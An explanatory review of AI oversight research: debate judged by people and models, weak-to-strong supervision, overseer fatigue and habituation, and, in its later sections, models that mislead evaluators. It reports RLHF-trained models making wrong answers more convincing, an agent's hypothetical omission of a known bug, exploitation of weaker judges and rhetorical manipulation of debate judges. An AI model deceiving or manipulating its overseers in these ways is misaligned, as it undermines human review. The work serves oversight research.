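Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, read debates before discussing them with others. Reading raised their accuracy by less, from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first of these groups and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second, and neither gain was significant alone. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people corrected a wrong answer and 25 gave up a right one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. So debate seems to have helped, but by about ten percentage points rather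 than sixteen.

Discussing the debate with other people didn't improve accuracy further. In the group of 127, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% during the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Combining people's separate answers looked more promising. When the researchers afterwards sorted individual judges into groups of three, the majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when weighted by confidence. After a debate, judges who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so people could decline the other cases and give better labels on fewer items.

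Eight language models also judged the debates. With no instructions about what to believe, they scored as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

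Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma-3-4B's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model the researchers also tested with a consultant, fell from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy.

### Do people correct themselves while models don't?

The study's results support a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, partly because the models had much less to correct. GPT-5.2 was wrong only 15.2% of the time before debate, so its 5.6-point gain removed 37% of its errors. The 92 people gained 16 points, which removed 28% of theirs. All eight models were also more accurate before any debate than the people were after one.

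The models probably knew most of the facts from their training data. A debate about supersonic aircraft gives most people new information, but it exposes a model that already knows the answer to a well-written argument for the wrong one. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, where neither kind of judge could know the answer in advance, people and models benefited equally from debate.

To give the models something to correct, Carro and colleagues also instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief, which lowered their accuracy before the debate to about 50%, close to the human level. Debate then significantly improved accuracy for two of the five commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, similar to the ten-point gain among people. The other three hardly changed.

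The models that received the false belief varied even more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But unlike the participants, the models had beliefs only in the sense that a prompt assigned them a perspective. The prompt told them to answer authentically from that perspective, and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that sticks to the false answer may be unpersuaded, or it may be following the first instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

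The three small open models favored whichever argument came first, which is also a simpler explanation for their losses than a failure to revise beliefs. The researchers presented each debate in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first, above its unaided score of 74.4%, and 42.4% of the time when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

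So the evidence is strongest for a difference between people and *small* models. That difference still matters a great deal for weak-to-strong experiments, because their supervisors are usually about as small as these models or smaller.

### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues tried to predict which model judges benefit from debate. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and the judge could see both the problem and the proposed solution. No model was assigned an answer to defend. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic, another instance of the same model, agreed or disagreed. The consultancy condition had no critic. Debate therefore had to beat a consultant that argued in good faith, which is harder than beating one assigned the wrong answer half of the time.

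Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table shows how much debate added to macro-F1 and the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the solution itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
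| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | None | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | None | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings with a gain, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because these two conditions were either both present or both absent in every pairing, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

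*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives a simpler summary, that debate helps once the judge's capability passes a threshold. At least across tasks, that capability can't be the judge's ability to solve the task, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone and still benefited from debate, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and did not benefit.

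Where debate helped, it lowered the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts. This is closer to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, in which Bob points to one error and the judge checks it, than to ten rounds of narrowing.

The judges that benefited also ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score. On these tasks, researchers could have used the critic's verdicts as labels, without a judge, and got about the same quality. The judge is necessary if the critic might mislead it, but the critics in this experiment had no incentive to do so.

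### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, citing reference sources, and the judges could question them. The researchers collected 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

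Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Both groups of human judges gained about seven percentage points from debate. In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions.

The seven-point gain is in line with the ten points in Carro and colleagues' pooled results, and it came from people with real and often strong beliefs. This makes it more likely that debate helps human judges in general, though modestly.

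Model judges did at least as well as people here:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o imitating a participant, debaters not told | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o imitating a participant, debaters told | 78.5% |

To imitate a participant, the model received a description of that person's age, education, politics and views on COVID-19.

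Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 58.6% in Carro and colleagues' experiment. The same small model matched the human judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates, and it was 19 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The two studies differ in too many ways to explain the contrast, but debaters who cite sources may give a small model more evidence to use than debaters who only make assertions. A small judge that fails in one debate format may therefore be adequate in another.

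### Training a student on debate-assisted labels

Sang and colleagues found that their 1.8-billion-parameter labeler benefited from a larger model's background knowledge, and they also tested it as a debate judge. Two copies of the larger model argued for and against each proposed answer to a science question, and the small model gave its label after reading their latest arguments.

| Labels | Label accuracy | Student's accuracy |
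|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| After one round of debate | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| After two rounds | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| After three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Debate made both the labels and the student slightly worse. The student lost only about 0.2 points for each point of label accuracy lost in the first round. Similarly, background knowledge had improved the student less than it improved the labels.

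In one example, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". The small model rejected this answer when asked directly but accepted it after reading the two arguments. Sang and colleagues suspected that a model of this size could not handle the long prompts. The debaters were also poor, as they were base models with no training in following instructions and learned the format only from a few examples in the prompt. The experiment is fair evidence that adding a debate to an ordinary small labeler can make its labels worse, but weak evidence about debate between competent debaters.

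Lang and colleagues, whose student models did improve, had a strong model argue both sides of each item and trained the weak model on the task with these arguments as part of its input. They also combined several weak models, which helped because the arguments were long and a single weak model used them less reliably.

The two experiments suggest that a weak model needs training on debates before it can judge them. That training requires correct labels, which in real use people would have only for easier questions.

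### What a small judge reproduces

A small model can reproduce the basic advantage of debate, which is that a judge who lacks information can pick it out of two opposing arguments. It can also match the accuracy of human judges, as Qwen2.5-7B did on the claims about COVID-19. But Rahman and colleagues also had models judge the claims that their participants had judged, and the verdicts often differed. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 67.9% of claims, although both were right about 70% of the time. The share of claims on which both were right follows from these figures:

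(0.701 + 0.698 − 0.321) / 2 ≈ 0.54

The human judges and GPT-4o disagreed on 32.1% of claims. Each was wrong on about 30%, so both were wrong on the same 14% or so, slightly under half of the human errors. If their errors had been unrelated, GPT-4o would have shared 30% of the human errors. A student trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would therefore learn from labels containing about half of the human judges' mistakes, plus a similar number that the humans didn't make.

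Telling the model whom to imitate did not solve this. The imitating models were more accurate than the people they imitated, but agreed with them on only 66.1% of claims after debates. The mismatch was worse in consultancy, where GPT-4o without a description agreed with people 52.2% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A model judge may therefore poorly predict how a person responds to a single persuasive advocate.

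A judge model of a few billion parameters that can't reliably process long transcripts, or that favors whichever argument comes first, will make debate look less effective than it would be with a person who can follow both sides. A model that can already answer the questions without the debate will make it look more effective, because its labels will be more accurate than a person's even if the debate doesn't improve them.

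Researchers who want a small model to stand in for human judges could check Elasky and colleagues' two conditions for both kinds of judge. This means measuring how much better the critic is than each unaided judge, and how often each judge checks the critic's claims. If people check the claims and the small model only summarizes them, the model's results will be weak evidence of how much debate can help people.

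## Overseers who learn while they supervise

Each participant in Carro and colleagues' debate experiments judged only one case, so nobody could apply what they had learned to another. People who oversee AI systems at work may judge hundreds of cases, often from the same system, and can learn from them, while a fixed labeler stays the same from one item to the next. The reviewer of the refund code, for example, learned that rounding each item separately costs the shop money, and started to require a voucher test.

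An overseer can learn at least four different things on the job:

| What the overseer learns | Example | Feedback needed | Available when nobody knows the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do the task better | How vouchers affect refunds | Correct answers, or consequences that reveal them | Rarely, and often late |
| The student's typical faults | The agent forgets to test mixed payments | Confirmed mistakes by the student | Only for faults that someone can detect |
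| What standard to apply | Rounding should favor the customer | A variety of outputs to react to | Yes, but nothing confirms that the new standard is better |
| Which cases to examine next | Older refund code needs another look | A sign of doubt, such as two judges disagreeing | Yes, except where every judge makes the same mistake |

### Practice with and without answers

Practice improves people's judgment much more reliably if someone tells them the right answers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Some participants, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right, while the others got their results only at the end.

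People with immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people without it. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial for people who got feedback, but did not change significantly over the 20 trials for those who didn't.

Feedback also made people's confidence more informative. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback did worse the more confident they felt, and they scored below chance when they were most certain. A few of them were wrong almost every time, probably because they had a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like and nothing corrected it. Their labels would be especially bad for a student model because the errors are systematic and a method that keeps only the most confident labels would select them.

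Like the group without feedback, an overseer working beyond human judgment has no feedback to learn from. Even feedback may not help much if one case teaches little about the next, as with Bowman and colleagues' participants, who learned each correct answer but hardly improved. Short training courses can also have little effect. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) cites an earlier study in which training people to recognize text by GPT-3 raised their accuracy only from chance to 55%.

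Overseers could instead practise on easier cases with known answers before moving on to harder ones. This assumes that the skill carries over, as does training a network to recognize a weak model's mistakes on easy tasks.

### Learning where one model goes wrong

An overseer who can't do the task better may still learn when to distrust a particular system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes this knowledge as a function that users learn over many interactions, which maps each input to "trust" or "don't trust".

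Such knowledge can be very useful if the fault is regular. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a combat game with an AI system that researchers had designed to fail in certain situations. For example, the system might stop attacking if there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this rule could lure enemies out of that corner, so they got good results even though they couldn't repair the system.

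People don't always form an accurate picture of an AI system, however. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. They also tended to overestimate the system's performance relative to their own.

What an overseer learns about a system can also go out of date. Bansal and colleagues worry that an update to a system can violate the expectations its users have formed. A student model keeps changing during training, so an overseer may learn to look for a fault that training has already removed and miss the one that replaced it. Learning a system's faults is probably more useful when people review a finished product for months than when they supervise a training run.

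### Criteria drift

Overseers may also change their minds about what counts as a good output. Shankar and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) called this "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners use a tool for evaluating language models. By default, the model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners chose criteria and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool looked for automatic checks that agreed with their grades.

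Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another practitioner was unsure whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

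The practitioners therefore needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could only work out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the practitioners were adapting them to this model's outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare the practitioners to teachers who change a marking scheme as they see more students' work, and suggest reassessing earlier outputs after a change. The refund reviewer did this by reopening two old approvals.

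It is less clear that the new criteria are better. A practitioner who notices a new kind of error has learned something, but one who relaxes the proper-noun rule may simply be getting used to what the model produces. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs, and the paper raises the question of how far such changes are merely reactions to the examples people happened to see. One way to find out would be to have two groups grade different models on the same task, then compare the standards they end up with.

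Criteria drift can't occur in a typical weak-to-strong experiment, because the researchers fix the correct answers in advance. If those answers changed halfway through, the supervisor's score and the ceiling would change too, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) would depend on which version the researchers used. The 2024 study found that language models also base criteria on the outputs they see, so researchers could still use a small model to study drift by showing it some of the student's work and asking it to revise its criteria.

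### New labels for the current model

Developers can collect human labels in one batch before training, or keep collecting them on the model's latest outputs. The second approach is called iterated or online human feedback. Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the following cycle:

1. Train the best chatbot they could with the current reward model.
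2. Ask crowdworkers to compare that chatbot's responses.
3. Add the comparisons to the existing data and train a new reward model.
4. Train a new chatbot with it, and repeat.

The extra work was done because the reward model became less reliable at high scores. Its first training data contained few very good responses, so it had little basis for choosing between two of them. A better chatbot produces more such responses, which people can then label.

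To check that the benefit didn't come only from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two chatbots with the same settings and equally large datasets. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other had about 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of responses a reward model picked as the best of several, and 15,000 comparisons from the iterated process. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

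The comparisons also got harder as the chatbot improved. The final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for early responses, 70% for picked responses and 67% for responses from the iterated process. The drop suggests that new labels become less informative, or at least harder to learn from, as the student improves.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Bai and colleagues, and later the developers of Meta's Llama 2, typically repeated the cycle about once a week. More recent work shortens it further. At Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules for training a model of nine billion parameters:

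- **Offline:** collect all comparisons on the original model's responses, then train.
- **Periodic:** collect new comparisons from an updated model after every 25,600 prompts, then retrain.
- **Online:** update both the reward model and the chatbot after every 64 prompts.
- **Information-directed:** as online, but choose which responses to compare according to how much the answer is likely to teach the reward model.

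The information-directed method did as well with fewer than 20,000 comparisons as the offline method did with 200,000. For each prompt, the chatbot writes 16 responses, and 100 slightly different versions of the reward model predict which response in each pair the rater will prefer. The rater then compares the pair on which those predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would give the reward model almost no information, but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would show how the rater reads the comment.

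The "human" in this experiment was itself a fixed model, a much larger reward model that Asghari and colleagues had trained on real human feedback. The tenfold saving came from the new schedule, the choice of responses to compare, and changes to the training method, not from any improvement in the rater. One of those changes, a small boost to every reward signal, stopped the chatbot's performance from collapsing partway through. Iterated feedback therefore exposes the labeler to the student's outputs but doesn't require the labeler to learn. Researchers could do the same in weak-to-strong experiments by letting the small model label the student's new outputs.

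It is uncertain whether this would help as much with a small model. The simulated rater was larger than the student, whereas a weak supervisor is smaller. The researchers also used the rater to measure the final result, so any mistakes the student learned from it would have counted as successes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise replaces human raters with a fixed model that is larger than the reward models it trains. A human rater might also find the selected pairs tiring, since some pairs that are hard for a reward model will be hard for people too.

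### Machine supervisors that change during training

Bootstrapping is the nearest equivalent to a learning overseer in the original weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues placed two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the strong student. The weak supervisor labels data for the first intermediate model, which then labels data for the second, which in turn labels data for the student.

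Bootstrapping raised PGR in chess, especially for the largest students, but brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modeling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising because students in chess recovered much less of the gap when it was large, so three small steps worked better than one big one. On the other tasks, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the gap widened, so small steps had no such advantage.

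Later work suggests that the quality of the labels passed along the chain matters a lot. In *Trust Functions*, the chain ran from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion, and at each step a network filtered out labels it classed as unreliable. On strategy games, the final student did better than it did with an unfiltered chain, with direct supervision from either the smallest model or one of 8 billion parameters, or with the same number of correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) warns that repeated training can make a model worse when the data are too poor.

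Bootstrapping uses a succession of supervisors, each a larger model than the last. No model in the chain learns from its experience of supervising, and each one's advantage over its predecessor comes mostly from pretraining. This is a reasonable model of a plan in which people align a slightly superhuman system and use it to align the next, but it provides little evidence about whether a person's labels improve with practice.

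Other methods do retrain the supervisor. *CARD* (2026) uses a large teacher to make a compact student more resistant to inputs designed to fool it. After the first round of training, it freezes the student and refines the teacher using the student's feedback and the discrepancies between the two. The teacher then supervises the same student again. CoWeST, a method described in *Allspark* (2026), trains a weak model on preferences derived from its interactions with a strong one. The weak model then supplies drafts and background information for the strong model to refine.

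Comparing the supervisor's judgments with the student's can also identify informative cases. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2025), the trained student becomes a teacher for the next round. New training pairs include videos that the student judges clearly different in quality but the weak model judges about the same, and vice versa. Researchers can choose these pairs without knowing the correct answers, although they might need those answers to label the pairs well.

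| Method | Better at the task | Student's faults | Revised standard | Choice of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Only by replacing the supervisor | No | No | No |
| *CARD* | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| CoWeST | Partly | Partly: it adapts to one partner | No | No |
| Video quality | Only by replacing the supervisor | No | No | Yes |
| Information-directed feedback | No | No | No | Yes, but the training system chooses, not the rater |

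None of these methods captures a change in the supervisor's standard. They also leave out an overseer who picks cases for reasons the training system can't calculate, such as the refund reviewer who went back to old approvals after hearing about the shop's losses.

### Fatigue and inconsistency

A clear advantage of a frozen model over a person is that it doesn't get tired or bored. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people through successive batches of labeling. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Runs of five or more became more common mainly for two of the annotators, in the same batches where agreement fell most steeply. The annotators seem to have been labeling without much thought.

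Even attentive people don't always repeat their own judgments. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each judged 80 items twice without being told that the items were repeated. One gave the same label both times for 61 items and the other for 67, whereas a fixed labeler would have done so for all 80. For one annotator, the share of items from 2026 papers labelled "annoying" also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches done on different days, though it was flat within each batch.

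Random inconsistency in an overseer's labels may do little harm, because the student model can average much of it out. A shift in the overseer's overall standard is worse, particularly if the items also change over time. When an overseer labels a new version of the student each week, researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether the student or the overseer has changed. Asking the overseer to relabel a few old items each week would help distinguish changes in the overseer from changes in the student.

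Some evidence suggests that people first improve and then tire within a single session. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to judge whether news texts were real and whether a person had written them. They report that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 texts and fell after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), which used the same online platform, found that people got worse at detecting fake news with long exposure, while their detection of AI writing stayed fairly stable.

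The turning point at 30 texts deserves little weight. Loth and colleagues report that 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts, which would make more than 5,000 judgments, but their dataset has only 2,318. By their own figures, most participants also stopped long before the thirtieth text.

### Habituation and growing trust

Over months, an overseer may also get so used to a system's work that they stop examining it closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers, who had each done at least ten such reviews, approved 30.1% of changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Of these reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

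The trend is larger when all the reviews are pooled and sorted by the reviewer's experience:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same repositories, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers didn't become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' changes didn't get noticeably smaller either. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mostly to longer queues.

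Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: justified trust, growing workload, and habituation. They favor habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But they did not directly measure the code's quality, and all four main agents received updates during 2025.

The drop in comments doesn't settle the question, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of every 100 changes are faulty and that a reviewer catches 12 of them and approves everything else:

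| | Faulty changes | Caught | Approved | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 12 | 88 | 8 |
| The agent improves, the reviewer stays as careful | 10 | 6 | 94 | 4 |
| The agent stays the same, the reviewer gets careless | 20 | 6 | 94 | 14 |

In the last two rows, the reviewer approves the same number of changes and has the same number of faults to comment on, but more than three times as many faults get through when the reviewer is careless. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to plant known faults at intervals and measure how many the reviewer catches, as McAleese and colleagues did with single reviews.

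Other evidence shows that people check less as they gain experience, but not whether they are wrong to do so. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users gave it more freedom. Growing trust may partly explain this, but the agent also improved over the period.

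In some cases, less checking clearly contributed to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. Otherwise, they would have had to answer hundreds of requests per session, many of which showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Fewer and clearer requests might therefore keep such overseers more attentive than telling them to be careful would.

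## Overseers who can be persuaded or deceived

A reviewer can miss faults through carelessness, but even a careful one can miss them if the system's explanation of its work is convincing enough. In a standard weak-to-strong experiment, the student can't persuade the small model that labels its training data, because the small model is never given the student's output. The small model's mistakes come only from gaps in its knowledge or ability.

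Once an overseer rates the student's own answers, training can exploit the overseer's mistakes. The share of answers that the overseer approves is

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × b

Here *c* is the share of answers that are correct, *a* is the share of correct answers the overseer accepts, and *b* is the share of wrong answers the overseer accepts. Developers want training to raise *c*, but it rewards the student just as much for raising *b* by making its wrong answers look better. On hard tasks, that may be easier than raising *c*.

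### Honest persuasion, selected error and deception

A student can influence its overseer in three ways, which the refund example can illustrate:

- Honest persuasion: the agent explains that the tax rules require the shop to round each item separately. This is true, and the reviewer changes their mind.
- Selected error: earlier training rewarded explanations that reviewers accepted. The agent's explanations have therefore become more convincing, whether or not the code works, although nobody planned this.
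- Deliberate deception: the agent has found the voucher bug and leaves it out of its explanation, because the reviewer would otherwise reject the change.

Good oversight requires overseers who are open to honest persuasion, since a reviewer who is wrong about the tax rules should change their mind. A student can neither deceive a fixed labeler nor correct its mistakes.

Selected error is harder to recognize than the other two because there may be no plan to discover. It also doesn't require a particularly capable model, only a reward that depends on what people find convincing and enough training for the student to learn what that is.

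### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The main evidence of selected error with human evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, which are now old and weak. One answered two-option questions about long texts and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

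The rewards imitated human judgment. For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, people in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

They then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge answers from before and after this training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

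| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' errors rose by 14.4 points. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to programs that didn't work. With the first reward model for reading, people ended up right 41.5% of the time on two-option questions, below the 50% expected from guessing.

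Carelessness doesn't explain this, since the programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. As a check, the researchers also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem lay in the imperfect reward, not in reinforcement learning itself.

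A small model chosen to match the programming students' accuracy before training would have been right about 69% of the time. It would have missed the students' later drop to 54%, because the quality of its own labels would not have changed. The students' additional errors also all favored the model being trained, which makes them a poor signal for correcting it.

The experiment is limited as a forecast because three minutes is very little time for a long text. An overseer with a day and better tools would presumably catch more. But the models never trained on feedback from these evaluators. They trained to satisfy two reward models and a pair of tests, and what they learned also worked on people. Researchers can therefore study part of the danger with a fixed judge, as long as the judge reads the student's work.

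Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, it separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly. On the model trained with the simple-test reward, it was not much better than guessing, so a method that catches deliberately trained deception may miss errors that the reward selected for.

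Later training experiments have mostly replaced human overseers with models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a weaker model judge improved debaters' mathematical accuracy but also taught them to exploit the judge.

### Altered arguments in detective debates

Debate should limit such errors, because an opponent can attack an argument that is convincing but wrong. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument can still affect the verdict. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused the innocent person whom readers had suspected most. The researchers let both debaters use the whole story but told them not to invent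 facts. Each side described the case, made its accusation and replied to the other.

The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply to appeal to a known weakness in human judgment, and left the other side's words alone. They targeted four weaknesses:

- anchoring, or giving too much weight to early information
- taking length for quality
- overlooking logical fallacies
- taking technical language for expertise

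They rewrote the culprit's accuser in some debates and the innocent person's accuser in others, so that they could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. This gave

4 stories × (1 original + 4 weaknesses × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

Each of the 369 participants read one debate and said who was guilty, with a small bonus for the right answer. Rewriting one side's arguments shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). For example, the side that spoke first won 67% of the time when its own arguments were rewritten and 50% of the time when its opponent's were. The 8.6-point shift is about half of that difference because it is measured from a debate in which neither side has the advantage.

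No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and the experiment was too small to show whether the techniques really differ.

The 8.6-point figure is also probably too high as an estimate of what happens when a debater adopts a certain style. Before the study, Liu and colleagues showed every rewritten debate to six language models. They kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the rewritten side and none changed the other way, and otherwise generated a new version. This selection makes the study a more realistic imitation of training, which also keeps whatever sways the judge. Participants never saw the discarded versions, so it is unclear how much the selection raised the figure.

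The shift is about as large as the seven to ten points of accuracy that people gained from debate in other experiments. Rhetoric doesn't necessarily cancel that gain, because its effects may largely offset each other if both debaters learn the same techniques. Debate would become less reliable if the techniques helped the side with the wrong answer more, but the study doesn't establish whether they do.

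Only 30% of participants who read a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side was biased. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so people who had already decided against a side may have been more willing to call it biased. The gap therefore doesn't establish that recognizing manipulation protects people from it.

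Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second, so overall they did little better than guessing. Speaking order may not explain all of the difference, because the researchers never swapped the speakers within a story, and two of the stories may have been harder. Of the participants who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, though better judges may already be more likely to look for it.

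### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI and human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with a person or an AI system. In the first three, the persuader argued for a position on British policy, usually for about 14 minutes. The table shows how far people's agreement with the position moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

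| Persuader | Shift towards the position |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | about 12.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments clearly outperformed the unrestricted AI systems. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in extra charitable donations as professional canvassers did.

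The advantage seems to come from volume. The unrestricted AI systems wrote replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while elite debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited it. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate claims did.

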